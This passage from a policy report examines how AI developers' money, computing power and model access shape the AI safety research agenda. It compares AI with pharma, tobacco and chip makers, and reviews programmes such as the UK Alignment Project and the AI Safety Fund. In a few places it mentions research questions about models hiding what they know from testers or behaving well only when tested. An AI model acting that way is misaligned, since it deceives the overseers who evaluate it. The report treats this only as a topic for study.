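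A similar process can change an agenda without anyone reaching a wrong answer. In the following case, which is invented, two equal sets of research groups work on different safety problems. Developers find one set's work useful, and their support lets it grow by 20% each round, while the other set stays the same size. After *t* rounds, the sponsored set's share of the field is:

1.2ᵗ / (1.2ᵗ + 1)

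| Rounds | Sponsored groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 10 | 86% | 14% |

No scientist has changed their mind, but if an official picks 12 experts at random, about ten will come from the sponsored groups, and the official can truthfully report that most experts favour those groups' problems. If public grants had also rewarded output from the start and raised the sponsored groups' growth to 30% a round, their share after ten rounds would be 93%. If the grants had instead helped the other groups grow by 10% a round, the sponsored groups' share would be 70%.

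Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found that papers with a company author got significantly more citations and more attention online. This may be because companies attract good researchers and have more computing power, but the extra attention still affects whose problems look central to the field.

### How far other industries are a guide

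The main review of industry's effect on the choice of research questions is by Alice Fabbri and colleagues. They searched three databases of published research for studies up to September 2017 and left out those that dealt only with later stages of research, such as methods and results. They found 36 studies, which the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) sums up by type:

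| Type of study | Number | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of topics by sponsor | 19 | Industry tends to favour research on things that companies can sell |
| Analyses of internal documents | 7 | Tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies promoted research that supported their policy positions and protected them in court |
| Surveys and interviews | 10 | Industry money went with a shift towards applied, commercial research |

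The internal documents are the best evidence of intent, but they cover only a few industries. The 19 comparisons are snapshots, so they can't show whether sponsors changed what researchers studied or picked researchers who were already studying it. The interviews may be the most useful part for someone choosing an expert panel, because researchers disagreed about how far industry should shape agendas, and their views tended to match whether they accepted its money.

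Some of the most striking figures come from narrow samples. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites another study by Fabbri and colleagues, in which 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry were about lack of exercise and 10% were about highly processed food. But the University of Sydney notes that only Coca-Cola and a research centre run by Mars had published enough detail to analyse. Researchers also disagree about whether commercial ties have significantly skewed academic agendas, according to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* It criticises both sides for relying on interviews, surveys and case studies, since scientists may not notice what influences them.

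In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) used public records rather than interviews to check 295 papers from leading journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties in 49% of the papers, though only 20% disclosed any link to industry. Across five topics, ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. The other three showed no clear difference.

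One would expect this pattern if companies preferred studies of users to studies of their products, but it appears in only two of the five topics, and the pattern alone cannot show what caused it. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the better policy was to ignore company-funded output when awarding grants. A funder who relied on papers' disclosures to do this would miss most company ties, because they are undeclared.

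Medicine is probably the best guide to how selection works, but it has protections that AI safety lacks. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that drug approval rules limit industry's power to bend research by limiting the variety of methods. Cardiologists could also settle their argument by counting deaths. Many AI safety questions concern harms that are rare or have not happened yet, so a sponsor's preferred measure could go unchallenged for longer.

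Food and tobacco companies used research to shift blame away from their products. Coca-Cola funded work on exercise, and tobacco companies promoted work on other causes of lung disease, such as asbestos. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) shows that accurate, high-quality research of this kind can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. If obesity is rising and someone learns that inactivity explains more of it than they thought, they will sensibly blame sugary drinks less. A reader who saw equally thorough research on both causes would get a fairer picture.

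AI research could mislead in the same way. Strauss and colleagues complain that developers' reports on risk concentrate on malicious users and ignore commercial uses that may do equal harm. Malicious use is a real danger, but an agenda limited to it would lead readers to blame bad customers rather than the product. The comparison with tobacco is weaker on motives, because tobacco companies had nothing to gain from proof that smoking kills, whereas AI developers would benefit from many safety findings and employ people who care a great deal about safety. Access may be a bigger problem in AI, because researchers often need a developer's permission to study its models or its users' records, whereas they could recruit smokers without asking a tobacco company.

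### Problems that are both convenient and important

Commercially convenient research can still improve safety, so a funder worried about narrowing would be mistaken to drop all of it. Research on preventing plane crashes saves lives, even though airlines also make more money when their planes don't crash. Convenience is a reason to expect a higher *d* in the earlier score, because developers are more likely to pay for the work themselves, but it is not a reason to lower *v*, the safety value of the research.

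It also helps to look at the question a project asks, because most topics include convenient questions and awkward ones:

| Topic | A more convenient question | A less convenient question |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to jailbreaks | Does a new defence block known attacks? | How cheaply can an expert defeat the defences in use today? |
| Interpretability | Why did the model make this mistake for a customer? | Does the model hide what it knows from testers? |
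| Dangerous capabilities | Does the model pass the developer's own tests? | What could a determined user get from it that those tests missed? |
| Harm to users | Can people learn to use chatbots more sensibly? | Which features of the product make people dependent on it? |

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Preventing jailbreaks protects a developer's reputation and reassures business customers, but it also protects people who have never used the model and could be harmed if it helped someone make a weapon. The topic therefore belongs on a public agenda, but developers will pay for many defences anyway. Public money probably adds more when it is spent on outsiders who try to break those defences and publish what they safely can.

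Interpretability makes it easier to fix a product, and a developer can cite progress in it to argue that strict rules are unnecessary. But it might also be one of the few ways to find out whether a model has learned to behave well only when tested. It is difficult to decide how much money interpretability should get. Strauss and colleagues contrast Anthropic's interpretability work with its own reports of people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political influence campaigns. They say these reports have not led to enough research on safeguards for models in use. Anthropic could fairly reply that interpretability is meant for more dangerous future models. Someone who expects those models soon will give it a larger share of the money, and can do so without caring whether Anthropic benefits.

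Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated tests for dangerous capabilities highly, particularly tests for cyberattacks, deception and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These tests are convenient for a developer only if its model passes, because a reassuring result helps it release the model and a worrying one may delay the release. It therefore matters more who designs the tests and who can publish the results than whether testing is on the agenda.

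Of the four, research on harm to users is the least convenient for developers. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's chatbots were addictive by design and encouraged self-harm among teenagers. Allegations don't show how common the harm is, and a topic isn't important just because it is awkward for developers. But so many people use chatbots that even a small average effect could matter, and it would be cheap to find out more before deciding how much to spend on this research.

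### When safety research makes models more capable

Some safety research is convenient for developers because it also makes models better at almost everything. Training on human feedback is the standard example. Critics say that public money for such work speeds the development of dangerous models and pays for product development. Supporters reply that developers adopt a safety method more readily if it also improves the product, and may never deploy one that makes a model less useful. The disagreement is largely about whether the research makes a model safer than equally capable models.

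Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure this in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They used standard tests to score dozens of language models for general capability, then checked how closely those scores correlated with the models' results on safety tests. For many safety tests the correlation was strong, so a developer could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The models studied are now old, and the safety gains may still be real, since a more capable model may well give more truthful answers. But there is little reason to spend public money on an improvement that comes with each new model anyway.

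In O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 study, specialists also rated research on emergence and scaling laws among the most promising. Emergence is the appearance of new abilities as models grow, and scaling laws predict how performance improves with more data and computing power. This research could help governments anticipate dangerous abilities, but it could also help developers plan more powerful models. Experts who care about safety evidently don't avoid a topic just because it's useful to developers.

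The extra risk also depends on *d*. When *d* is high, a grant adds little research, so it adds little to either capabilities or safety. The risk is greatest when developers would not have done the work themselves, or when they spend the money they save on building a stronger model.

A funder can ask applicants to report safety gains at a fixed level of capability. Suppose a new training method raises a model's score on an honesty test from 60 to 70, but other models as capable as the newly trained one already average 68. Then only two of the ten points justify calling the project safety research.

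## Reserving money for problems developers would leave out

Neglected topics compete for money every year with topics that have more researchers, better data and friendlier sponsors. Even a funder that has noticed the research agenda narrowing may keep awarding most of its grants to the stronger topics. Ring-fencing protects some topics from this competition by reserving a share of the budget in advance for named problems. The hard part is choosing the right problems, because other priorities cannot draw on the money once it is reserved.

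### How to find undone science

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that social movements or other civil society groups think could bring broad benefits, but that funders and scientists leave unfunded, unfinished or ignored (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, *Undone Science*, 2010). Looking for undone science adds to a count of published papers, because there are people who want the answers and can explain what they would do with them.

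Frickel and colleagues bring together four studies, three of them on environmental health, and don't claim that the findings hold in every field. But the studies suggest where a funder could look for problems that developers would leave out.

Existing regulation is a good place to start looking for neglected problems. In a dispute over chlorine-based chemicals around the Great Lakes, American and Canadian regulators judged chemicals one at a time. Companies kept developing new chlorine compounds, regulators looked for individual ones they could prove harmful, and nobody was responsible for developing alternatives to chlorine. Campaigners also argued that testing tens of thousands of substances separately was impossible, so paying for more tests would prolong a system that couldn't work. Frickel and colleagues call such testing "undoable science". A funder of AI safety research could ask whether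 testing models has the same problem. If evaluators can't keep pace with new releases, some of their money might do more good if it went to designs that need less testing.

Researchers also know which topics they have avoided. In interviews for another of the studies, 41 leading scientists said unwritten rules often limited their work more than formal ones did. They had learned these rules by watching colleagues get into trouble. Some of the pressure came from campaigners rather than companies. Alcohol researchers, for example, wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but feared hostility from people who accept only abstinence. A funder should therefore ask researchers in private what they have decided not to study, and shouldn't assume that campaigners always want more research.

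Affected groups also disagree among themselves. A minority of breast cancer advocates wanted more research into environmental causes, while most supported the priorities of mainstream cancer research. A funder that consulted only the largest patient group would have missed the question about environmental causes.

The families of heavy chatbot users could probably name some undone science in AI, as could teachers whose pupils have stopped practising a skill. Chalkidis and Søgaard found almost no research on either problem. Consulting the people affected works less well for catastrophic risks, because a disaster that hasn't happened has no victims. For those risks a funder has to rely more on experts, including people who work for developers.

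### The campaign for a cleaner chip

In its fifth year, SEMATECH faced a demand to reserve money for environmental work. The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* describes the campaign as of January 1992. Chip factories used dangerous gases and toxic solvents, some of which had serious effects on workers' reproductive health. The Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of community, labour and environmental groups, wanted Congress to make the environment an explicit goal of SEMATECH and give it a separate item in the budget. Lenny Siegel, one of the environmentalists, thought the industry just wasn't structured to prevent pollution, though he didn't accuse chip makers of opposing prevention.

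SEMATECH replied that it was already doing a great deal. It had shown how to reprocess acid for reuse, which also made the acid purer, and had replaced some hazardous gases, such as arsine, with safer solids. But it did not give the campaigners the list of dangerous substances they requested. In September 1991 it broke off talks after a local organiser criticised it in the press. In November it said it was open to talks again, on the same day the campaigners published their letters to two congressmen.

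The campaigners admitted that they had little influence in Congress. They had an opportunity because SEMATECH needed Congress to renew its funding that year and was losing one of its members. It is unclear whether Congress then reserved money for cleaner production, or how much, so it would be rash to attribute what followed to reserved funding.

According to the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor, SEMATECH and its manufacturing arm ran environmental programmes for 15 years. Some of their projects cut utility use by 10–20% by recycling purified water and improving air conditioning.

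These gains are real, but they also save chip makers money. The campaigners had been most worried about toxic chemicals, and there was some progress on those too. The National Science Foundation (1996) reported that most chip makers had voluntarily stopped using one group of cleaning solvents, ethylene-based glycol ethers, and that the industry was looking for safe replacements. SEMATECH also assessed the hazards of new chemicals, so its programme wasn't only about saving money, but commercial benefits remained important. Even a university centre for cleaner chip making, the Center for Environmentally Benign Semiconductor Manufacturing, lists better performance and lower costs before health and the environment in its mission, as set out in *Bringing Sustainability to Semiconductor Manufacturing*.

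Thirty years later, as the government prepared to subsidise chip makers again, CWA, a communications workers' union, quoted Rand Wilson calling for research money for safer technologies. He is apparently the same man who coordinated the 1992 campaign, which had asked for much the same thing. A campaigner's demand is weak evidence of how far the chemistry had advanced, but it suggests that the people who wanted the research didn't think anyone had finished it.

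A budget item called "environment" would have covered both water bills and workers' health. A funder that wants research on workers' health should reserve money for a specific question, such as which solvents harm workers and what could replace them. Money for "harm to chatbot users" could similarly go increasingly to the questions that suit developers.

### Epidemics and the Innovative Medicines Initiative

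The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) had a public mission but left much of the agenda to companies. It was a partnership between the European Commission and EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, that ran in two phases from 2008 to 2020. One of its official purposes was to correct market failures, such as the shortage of research on diseases whose treatments would earn little. But it grew out of a European Technology Platform for which EFPIA had identified the main barriers to innovation.

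In *New reports* (2020), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner, Global Health Advocates, accused industry lobby groups of preventing IMI from investing meaningfully in epidemic preparedness. Their best evidence is minutes from IMI's Governing Board. Corporate Europe Observatory's *More private than public* (2020) reports that in March 2018 the Commission proposed making "biopreparedness" (preparedness for epidemics) a "regulatory topic", but industry rejected the idea. The board also expected no immediate investment alongside CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Two years later, with COVID-19 spreading, IMI hurriedly offered €45 million for research on treatments and diagnostics.

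The minutes are rare written evidence that companies turned down a topic a public funder had asked for. They don't prove the whole charge, because a "regulatory topic" sounds narrower than a programme of vaccine research, and nobody can know whether Europe would have been better prepared two years later if the companies had accepted it.

Something similar had happened with Ebola. IMI's original research agenda didn't include the disease, and the Commission asked IMI to work on it only after the 2014 outbreak in West Africa. IMI then put nearly €5 million into a project on a promising vaccine, but trials began in March 2015, after the epidemic had peaked. A Canadian government laboratory had shown as early as 2003 that the vaccine might work, and had then licensed it to a company that did not develop it further. Public money had paid for the discovery, but nobody had paid for the development.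 Reserving money for basic research on Ebola would not have fixed this. A funder needs to find out which step is missing, because a new way of monitoring AI models is also of little use if nobody pays to turn it into a working tool.

To test IMI's wider priorities, Corporate Europe Observatory compared its projects with 25 research areas that the World Health Organization had recommended in 2013, in a report commissioned by the Commission itself. Some of the results were:

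| Priority area | IMI projects found |
|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 17 |
| Diabetes | 12 |
| Cancer | 10 |
| Antimicrobial resistance | 9 |
| Influenza | 4 |
| Tuberculosis | 2 |
| Malaria | 0 or 1 |
| Hearing loss | 0 |
| Low back pain | 0 |
| Conditions of newborn babies | 0 |

Cancer already received more than a third of private drug research, so public money probably added less there than it would have in a neglected area. But the comparison is rough, because the campaigners searched project summaries for keywords and counted projects instead of euros. They counted no projects on ischaemic heart disease, although IMI had three on cardiovascular disease. The nine projects on antimicrobial resistance also weaken their charge, since they use antibiotics as an example of market failure. Companies will evidently work on some unprofitable problems when the public shares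 the cost.

IMI told the campaigners that it had not focused on HIV or diseases of poverty because its job was to improve the health of European citizens. It also wanted to avoid duplicating other EU programmes, including one that runs clinical trials with developing countries. Avoiding duplication is sensible if somebody checks that the other programmes fill the gap. The focus on European health might explain the lack of malaria research, but HIV was spreading in parts of Europe too, and Europeans also suffer from back pain and hearing loss.

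In its *Statement on the Corporate Europe Observatory Report on the Innovative Medicines Initiative*, the trade association EFPIA called the report biased and pointed to the results of more than 100 projects, including 69 new drug targets. According to the medical journal Prescrire (2022), IMI's leaders congratulated themselves after ten years on a unique model that had benefited patients. But finding dozens of drug targets for Alzheimer's disease, for example, would not show that public money was more useful there than in research on epidemics.

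The official evaluations did not settle this, though they should have. The 2017 interim evaluation, as quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, found that IMI still had no monitoring system based on performance indicators, although two earlier evaluations had recommended one. By then, the public had committed €2.6 billion over almost ten years. Without indicators tied to its original goals, IMI could not show that it was meeting public health needs, and its critics had to rely on counting projects.

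EFPIA had also once told companies that joining could bring large savings because, in some cases, IMI projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". That is close to a definition of crowding out. Sharing the work may still have saved money by avoiding duplication, but a fund for market failures is supposed to pay for work that companies wouldn't otherwise do.

IMI's duty to correct market failures did not stop companies from refusing a topic. Reserving money for a topic would make it harder for companies to block, but only if the funder was willing to spend the money without them. Drug companies contributed staff and other resources to IMI. AI developers might similarly contribute computing power, but withhold it from research they dislike. The funder should therefore choose at least some reserved problems that independent teams can study without a developer's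 help.

### When people inside the companies ask for a slowdown

The drug industry's record suggests that companies will leave out research that could hurt sales, but some evidence from AI points the other way. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories argued that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

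This is an awkward topic for a developer to propose, since the tools could delay its own products. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement.

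In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators by then, and that work is better evidence than the essay.

The signatories of the July statement include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and the chief scientist of Meta AI, who all have a good deal of say over what their companies do. But the people who added comments did so in a personal capacity, and no company promised to pay for the research. The signatories also chose themselves, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. Even if they believe every word of the statement, they might not fund the work, because a tool for slowing everybody down is of little use to a company whose rivals don't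 use it. In the earlier score, *d* is therefore probably low, which makes the topic a good candidate for public money.

A slowdown could also protect the leading companies. Amodei himself argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether it would also increase the leaders' advantage depends on what the rules limit. Suppose the leading company's model scores 100 on a capability scale, a rival's scores 80, and both improve by ten points a month, so the rival is two months behind. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the gap stays at 20 points, but the rival is now four months behind. If the rule instead stops everyone at 110 until they pass a safety test, the leader reaches that limit in one month and the rival in three, and the lead disappears unless the leader passes the test first.

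In the November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but that its strategy of drawing other companies towards safer practices works better when it is ahead. Somebody who sincerely believes this has a safety reason to want rules that also benefit Anthropic. The antitrust lawsuit over the companies' public support for slowing down gives those companies another reason to want the government involved.

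Tools for pacing should therefore be candidates for reserved money, but leading developers shouldn't decide which tools get studied. The statement leaves this open. Researchers could work on ways to measure how much of AI research is automated, or to check from outside whether a company is keeping to a limit. They should also study how each kind of limit would affect smaller companies.

The statement also suggests a way to find undone science: invite developers' staff to nominate topics as individuals, in confidence and separately from anything their companies submit. Company representatives on IMI's board rejected a topic when they spoke for the industry, while AI researchers speaking for themselves asked for one that could constrain their employers. Two cases from different industries can't prove that whom people speak for explains the difference, but a funder loses little by inviting these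 nominations.

### Setting up the reserve

Anyone should be able to nominate a problem for the reserve, including affected groups, researchers and developers' staff. The agenda committee members with no ties to developers should then choose among the nominations. Developers could argue, with spending figures, that a topic is already well funded, but they would have no vote on this part of the budget. Each nomination should state a question, who would use the answer, and which step nobody is paying for. This requirement would have exposed the gap in Ebola research, and would make it harder for a grant on workers' health to end up paying for water recycling.

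The number of teams the reserve needs to support is a useful guide to its size, though there is no formula. A fifth of a £15 million budget is £3 million. If a project costs £300,000, that pays for ten projects, or two teams on each of five problems, so a problem is still studied if one of its teams fails. A reserve of 5% would pay for two or three projects, which is unlikely to persuade many researchers to change fields. Half the budget would probably be more than the available teams could use well at first. A fifth is a reasonable starting point, and the funder can change it after seeing what kind of applications arrive.

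The reserve should last about five years. AI Forge's twelve-month awards may suit teams that already work on a problem, but training a new researcher takes at least three years, and an established one will hesitate to switch subjects for a single grant. Short-term funding also encourages researchers to relabel their existing work. Because AI changes quickly, some questions will go out of date within five years, so the committee should be able to replace a question each year while keeping the total fixed and honouring existing grants.

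The funder should write down at the start what evidence would end the reservation for a problem. The best outcome is that the problem no longer needs protection, because developers' confidential spending figures show that they now pay for the work, or because proposals on the topic have won grants in the open competition two years running. Research may also show that a problem matters less than people feared. For example, several sound studies might find that people who rely on AI for a task quickly recover the skill when they need it. The funder might also find that the problem is too hard to study for now, because two well-advertised calls for proposals have failed to produce a credible method. Without such tests, researchers who depend on the money are likely to keep finding reasons to continue. A developer's complaint that the results are unfair should not count as evidence unless the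 developer can show what is wrong with them.

### What if the proposals are weak?

One objection to reserving money is that it goes to proposals that would have lost an open competition. In a sense this is true by design, since proposals that could win anyway don't need a reserve. The strength of the objection depends on how much worse these proposals are than the ones they displace, and on whether the reviewers' scores can be trusted.

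A reserve limits the loss of safety value because it displaces only the weakest winners of the open competition. Suppose a funder has £15 million, and reviewers score projects by the safety value that each pound adds. The best £12 million of open projects average 6 and the last £3 million average 3, for a total of 81 (12 × 6 + 3 × 3). If the funder spends the last £3 million on reserved projects that average 2.5 instead, the total falls to 79.5, a loss of about 2%. If reviewers had marked those projects down by one point because the topics were unfamiliar, their true average is 3.5 and the total rises to 82.5. But if the reserved projects are worth only 0.5, the total falls to 73.5, a loss of about 9%.

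Much therefore depends on keeping out very poor proposals. This could be difficult in the first year, since Favaloro's team at Open Philanthropy found fewer excellent projects than it expected even across all of technical AI safety. A reserve should have a minimum standard, and reviewers should be free to leave money unspent when too few proposals meet it.

The rule for unspent money affects how people judge applications. If the money returned to the general budget straight away, reviewers who preferred other topics would have a reason to reject everything. If officials had to spend it by the end of the year, they would have a reason to approve nearly anything. Letting it roll over for two years before returning it to the general budget would weaken both incentives.

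Some proposals are weak because nobody has yet paid for the groundwork. The funder could give 20 teams £30,000 each, a total of £600,000 or a fifth of the first year's reserve, to run a pilot, find collaborators or negotiate access to data. The teams could then compete for full grants. If most ran into the same obstacle, such as a lack of records of how people use chatbots over time, the funder would do better to pay for one good collection of records than for ten studies without them.

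The funder can also test the objection. After five years, it could ask independent experts to rate the results of the reserved projects and of the open projects that only just won funding, without telling them which were which. If the reserved projects did clearly worse, the funder should reduce the reserved share. If they did as well or better despite lower initial scores, it should re-examine how its reviewers score unfamiliar work.

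## Taking developers' money, computing power and model access

A reserve of £3 million doesn't pay for much research, so a public funder has good reason to welcome money, computing power or model access from developers. All three let researchers do more, but a company can later refuse to supply them.

Four programmes have used companies' money to study those companies' products. They differ in who chose the problems, who picked the grants, what the companies gave and what they could withdraw.

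### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and private investors would back commercial ideas. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the new total at about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

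UK AISI wrote the agenda, which is about how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. *Our priority research areas* divides these challenges into questions for particular disciplines, starting with the most theoretical. In its introduction to the list, UK AISI said it had chosen to focus on areas that the AI safety community underrated, which is a sensible way to look for research that would not happen otherwise.

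The institute also admitted that it covered some areas in more detail because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. Many of the alignment questions concerned debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had contributed to the theory of debate. The agenda therefore probably leaned towards the research interests of the institute's own staff, who were public employees. Applicants who wanted more ideas could follow links to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and the institute welcomed good projects outside its own list.

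UK AISI says seven expert advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. Two of them have ties to developers. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. The official lists show Levine's tie but describe Kolter only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Nothing suggests that Kolter had any part in OpenAI's later decision to contribute, but the government could have mentioned the connection when it announced the money. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants.

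UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about one in 13 of all applications and three in five of those shortlisted. It rejected most applications in the first round, for which the timetable in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week.

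The institute's staff judged the first round and then helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that a separate panel judged the final versions, to avoid "advocacy bias". This is a good rule, because anyone who has spent three weeks improving a proposal will want it to win.

### What OpenAI says about its grant

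OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that can get funding. The dates support this. Full applications were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI's grant was announced, so the grant can't have affected which problems were on the list or who applied. The 60 projects received about £450,000 each on average, so OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for roughly 12 of them.

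However, the rules gave backers more freedom than OpenAI says it used. Each one could "review and score applications according to their own criteria", and limits on publication could depend on a project's funding source. A backer could also restrict what its contribution paid for. Canada's contribution of up to $1 million, for example, was specifically for Canadian research, according to CIFAR, the institute through which it paid. That restriction doesn't harm safety, but a developer could use the same freedom to support only the methods it found convenient, as drug companies did in heart research. There is no evidence that any developer has done so.

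OpenAI also says that in many kinds of useful research "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". It would like outsiders to do conceptual, theoretical and speculative work, and companies to do the research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. This helps a funder estimate crowding out, since OpenAI is more or less saying which research it doesn't expect to do itself.

This division of labour is also convenient for OpenAI, because theorists rarely embarrass a company by finding a fault in its latest model. Independent testing needs frontier models too, and a funder that accepted OpenAI's division would leave much of that testing to the companies. The argument is sound for theory, but funders should not use it to decide who examines the companies' products.

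The three grants that UK AISI chose to highlight fit OpenAI's description. LawZero is designing an AI system with little capacity to act for itself, economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI, and a Stanford team wants to make the results of training more predictable. The Stanford team will also check whether one of its changes makes training faster and improves performance, so its work could be useful to developers too. But UK AISI picked these three from 60 projects, so they are a poor guide to the whole portfolio.

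The companies' main power over the Alignment Project is that they can decline to fund another round. The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, so the change can't be attributed to the companies. Still, a researcher who changed fields for an 18-month grant has no obvious follow-on grant to apply for.

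### A private grant four times the size

Some of the people behind the Alignment Project have moved to Resolution, a private non-profit that will work on alignment theory, experiments to test it, and ways to automate both. Irving and two colleagues from the institute's alignment team are among its founders. In 2026 Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That single grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's £27 million fund (about $36 million at the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement), which is backed by several governments and four big technology companies.

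Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to its first awards, but it gave hundreds of teams a chance to compete. Resolution's grant supports a single organisation, which hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and plans to pass a small part of the money on to other researchers.

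The grant is well designed because none of the money depends on what Resolution discovers. This matters because Resolution stayed outside the companies partly so that it could speak up if it found only obstacles to alignment. Its founders also think that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. Resolution is guaranteed $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs.

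Resolution still depends on one donor, whose future income depends partly on AI companies' share prices, as Stan pointed out. It may also depend on developers for access to the newest models, which even $160 million doesn't guarantee. Its founders expect companies to keep some of their best models from general release for long periods and share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security.

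### The AI Safety Fund

A sponsor can end up running a programme that began under independent management, as happened with the AI Safety Fund. The fund started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The four companies had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but a separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, initially ran the fund.

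Meridian invited selected researchers to apply for the first grants, which were for new ways of testing models. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024) stated that the fund would support research only on models that companies had already deployed. This restriction was practical because outsiders can easily access those models, but it excluded research on a model while the results could still affect the decision to release it.

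Meridian then held open competitions on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The AI Safety Fund's *AISF Biosecurity RFP* and *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* gave examples of suitable research but welcomed other relevant topics in their fields.

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. In December the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported that 11 teams, chosen from over 100 proposals, had received more than $5 million. About half of the projects concern biological or cyber threats, and no project title mentions everyday harm to users. But two projects deal with groups of interacting AI systems, a topic that companies had neglected in their own published work.

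These 11 grants came from Meridian's calls, so they are weak evidence of the Forum's own priorities. The emphasis on weapons and hacking predates the handover. The independent manager had followed a mission, which the companies helped set, that focused on dangerous capabilities and how to test for them.

The clearest change is in the plan for the remaining money. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", whereas Meridian's calls had invited any relevant proposal within a field. This could be narrowing, because the developers' own body now decides which bottlenecks are urgent, or it could be a sensible way to spend what is left of a small fund. One case can't show which explanation is right, especially before the Forum has published the grants it makes under the new plan. The case does show that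 independent management can end by accident, and that the sponsors may be the only people ready to take over.

The Forum has also set a good example. With Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, it is funding a laboratory study of whether an AI model helps novices carry out biological procedures. One group uses the model and the other has only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (2025) explains that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review the results and decide when to release them. A bad result might embarrass the companies, so it is reassuring that they will not decide this themselves.

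### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation agreed to jointly fund research on fairness in AI, and each planned to contribute $10 million over three years. The call for proposals covered topics such as transparency, bias and ways to check whether a system is fair. The foundation ran its usual peer review and said Amazon would have no role in choosing the grants.

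Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (*Nature*, 2019) that companies should contribute to the debate about AI but should not frame the research on how their products affect society. He thought public research should counterbalance research that companies pay for, and objected that the foundation had lent Amazon its reputation by sharing a programme with it, in return for about $7.6 million, or 0.03% of what Amazon spent on research and development in 2018. Benkler acknowledged the peer review, but argued that Amazon kept contractual, technical and organisational means of promoting the projects that suited it.

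Amazon had a stake in the subject. A few months earlier, Raji and Buolamwini had reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that Amazon's face-analysis software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong about 31% of the time. Amazon disputed their method.

The foundation's safeguards are a good answer to the worry that Amazon would pick friendly researchers. They don't address Benkler's point about framing, because peer reviewers can only judge proposals that fit the call. The call's stated goal was trustworthy AI that people would readily accept and deploy. A researcher asking whether the police should use face recognition at all would have had a harder time fitting that goal than one trying to make it equally accurate for everyone. The biofuels platform had a similar problem when it took the expansion of biofuels as its starting point.

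Benkler's article appeared before the programme had made any awards, so it describes a risk but offers no evidence of harm. The foundation could have removed most of that risk by writing the call itself and then inviting Amazon to contribute. The Alignment Project did roughly this with OpenAI, though Anthropic and AWS backed it from the start.

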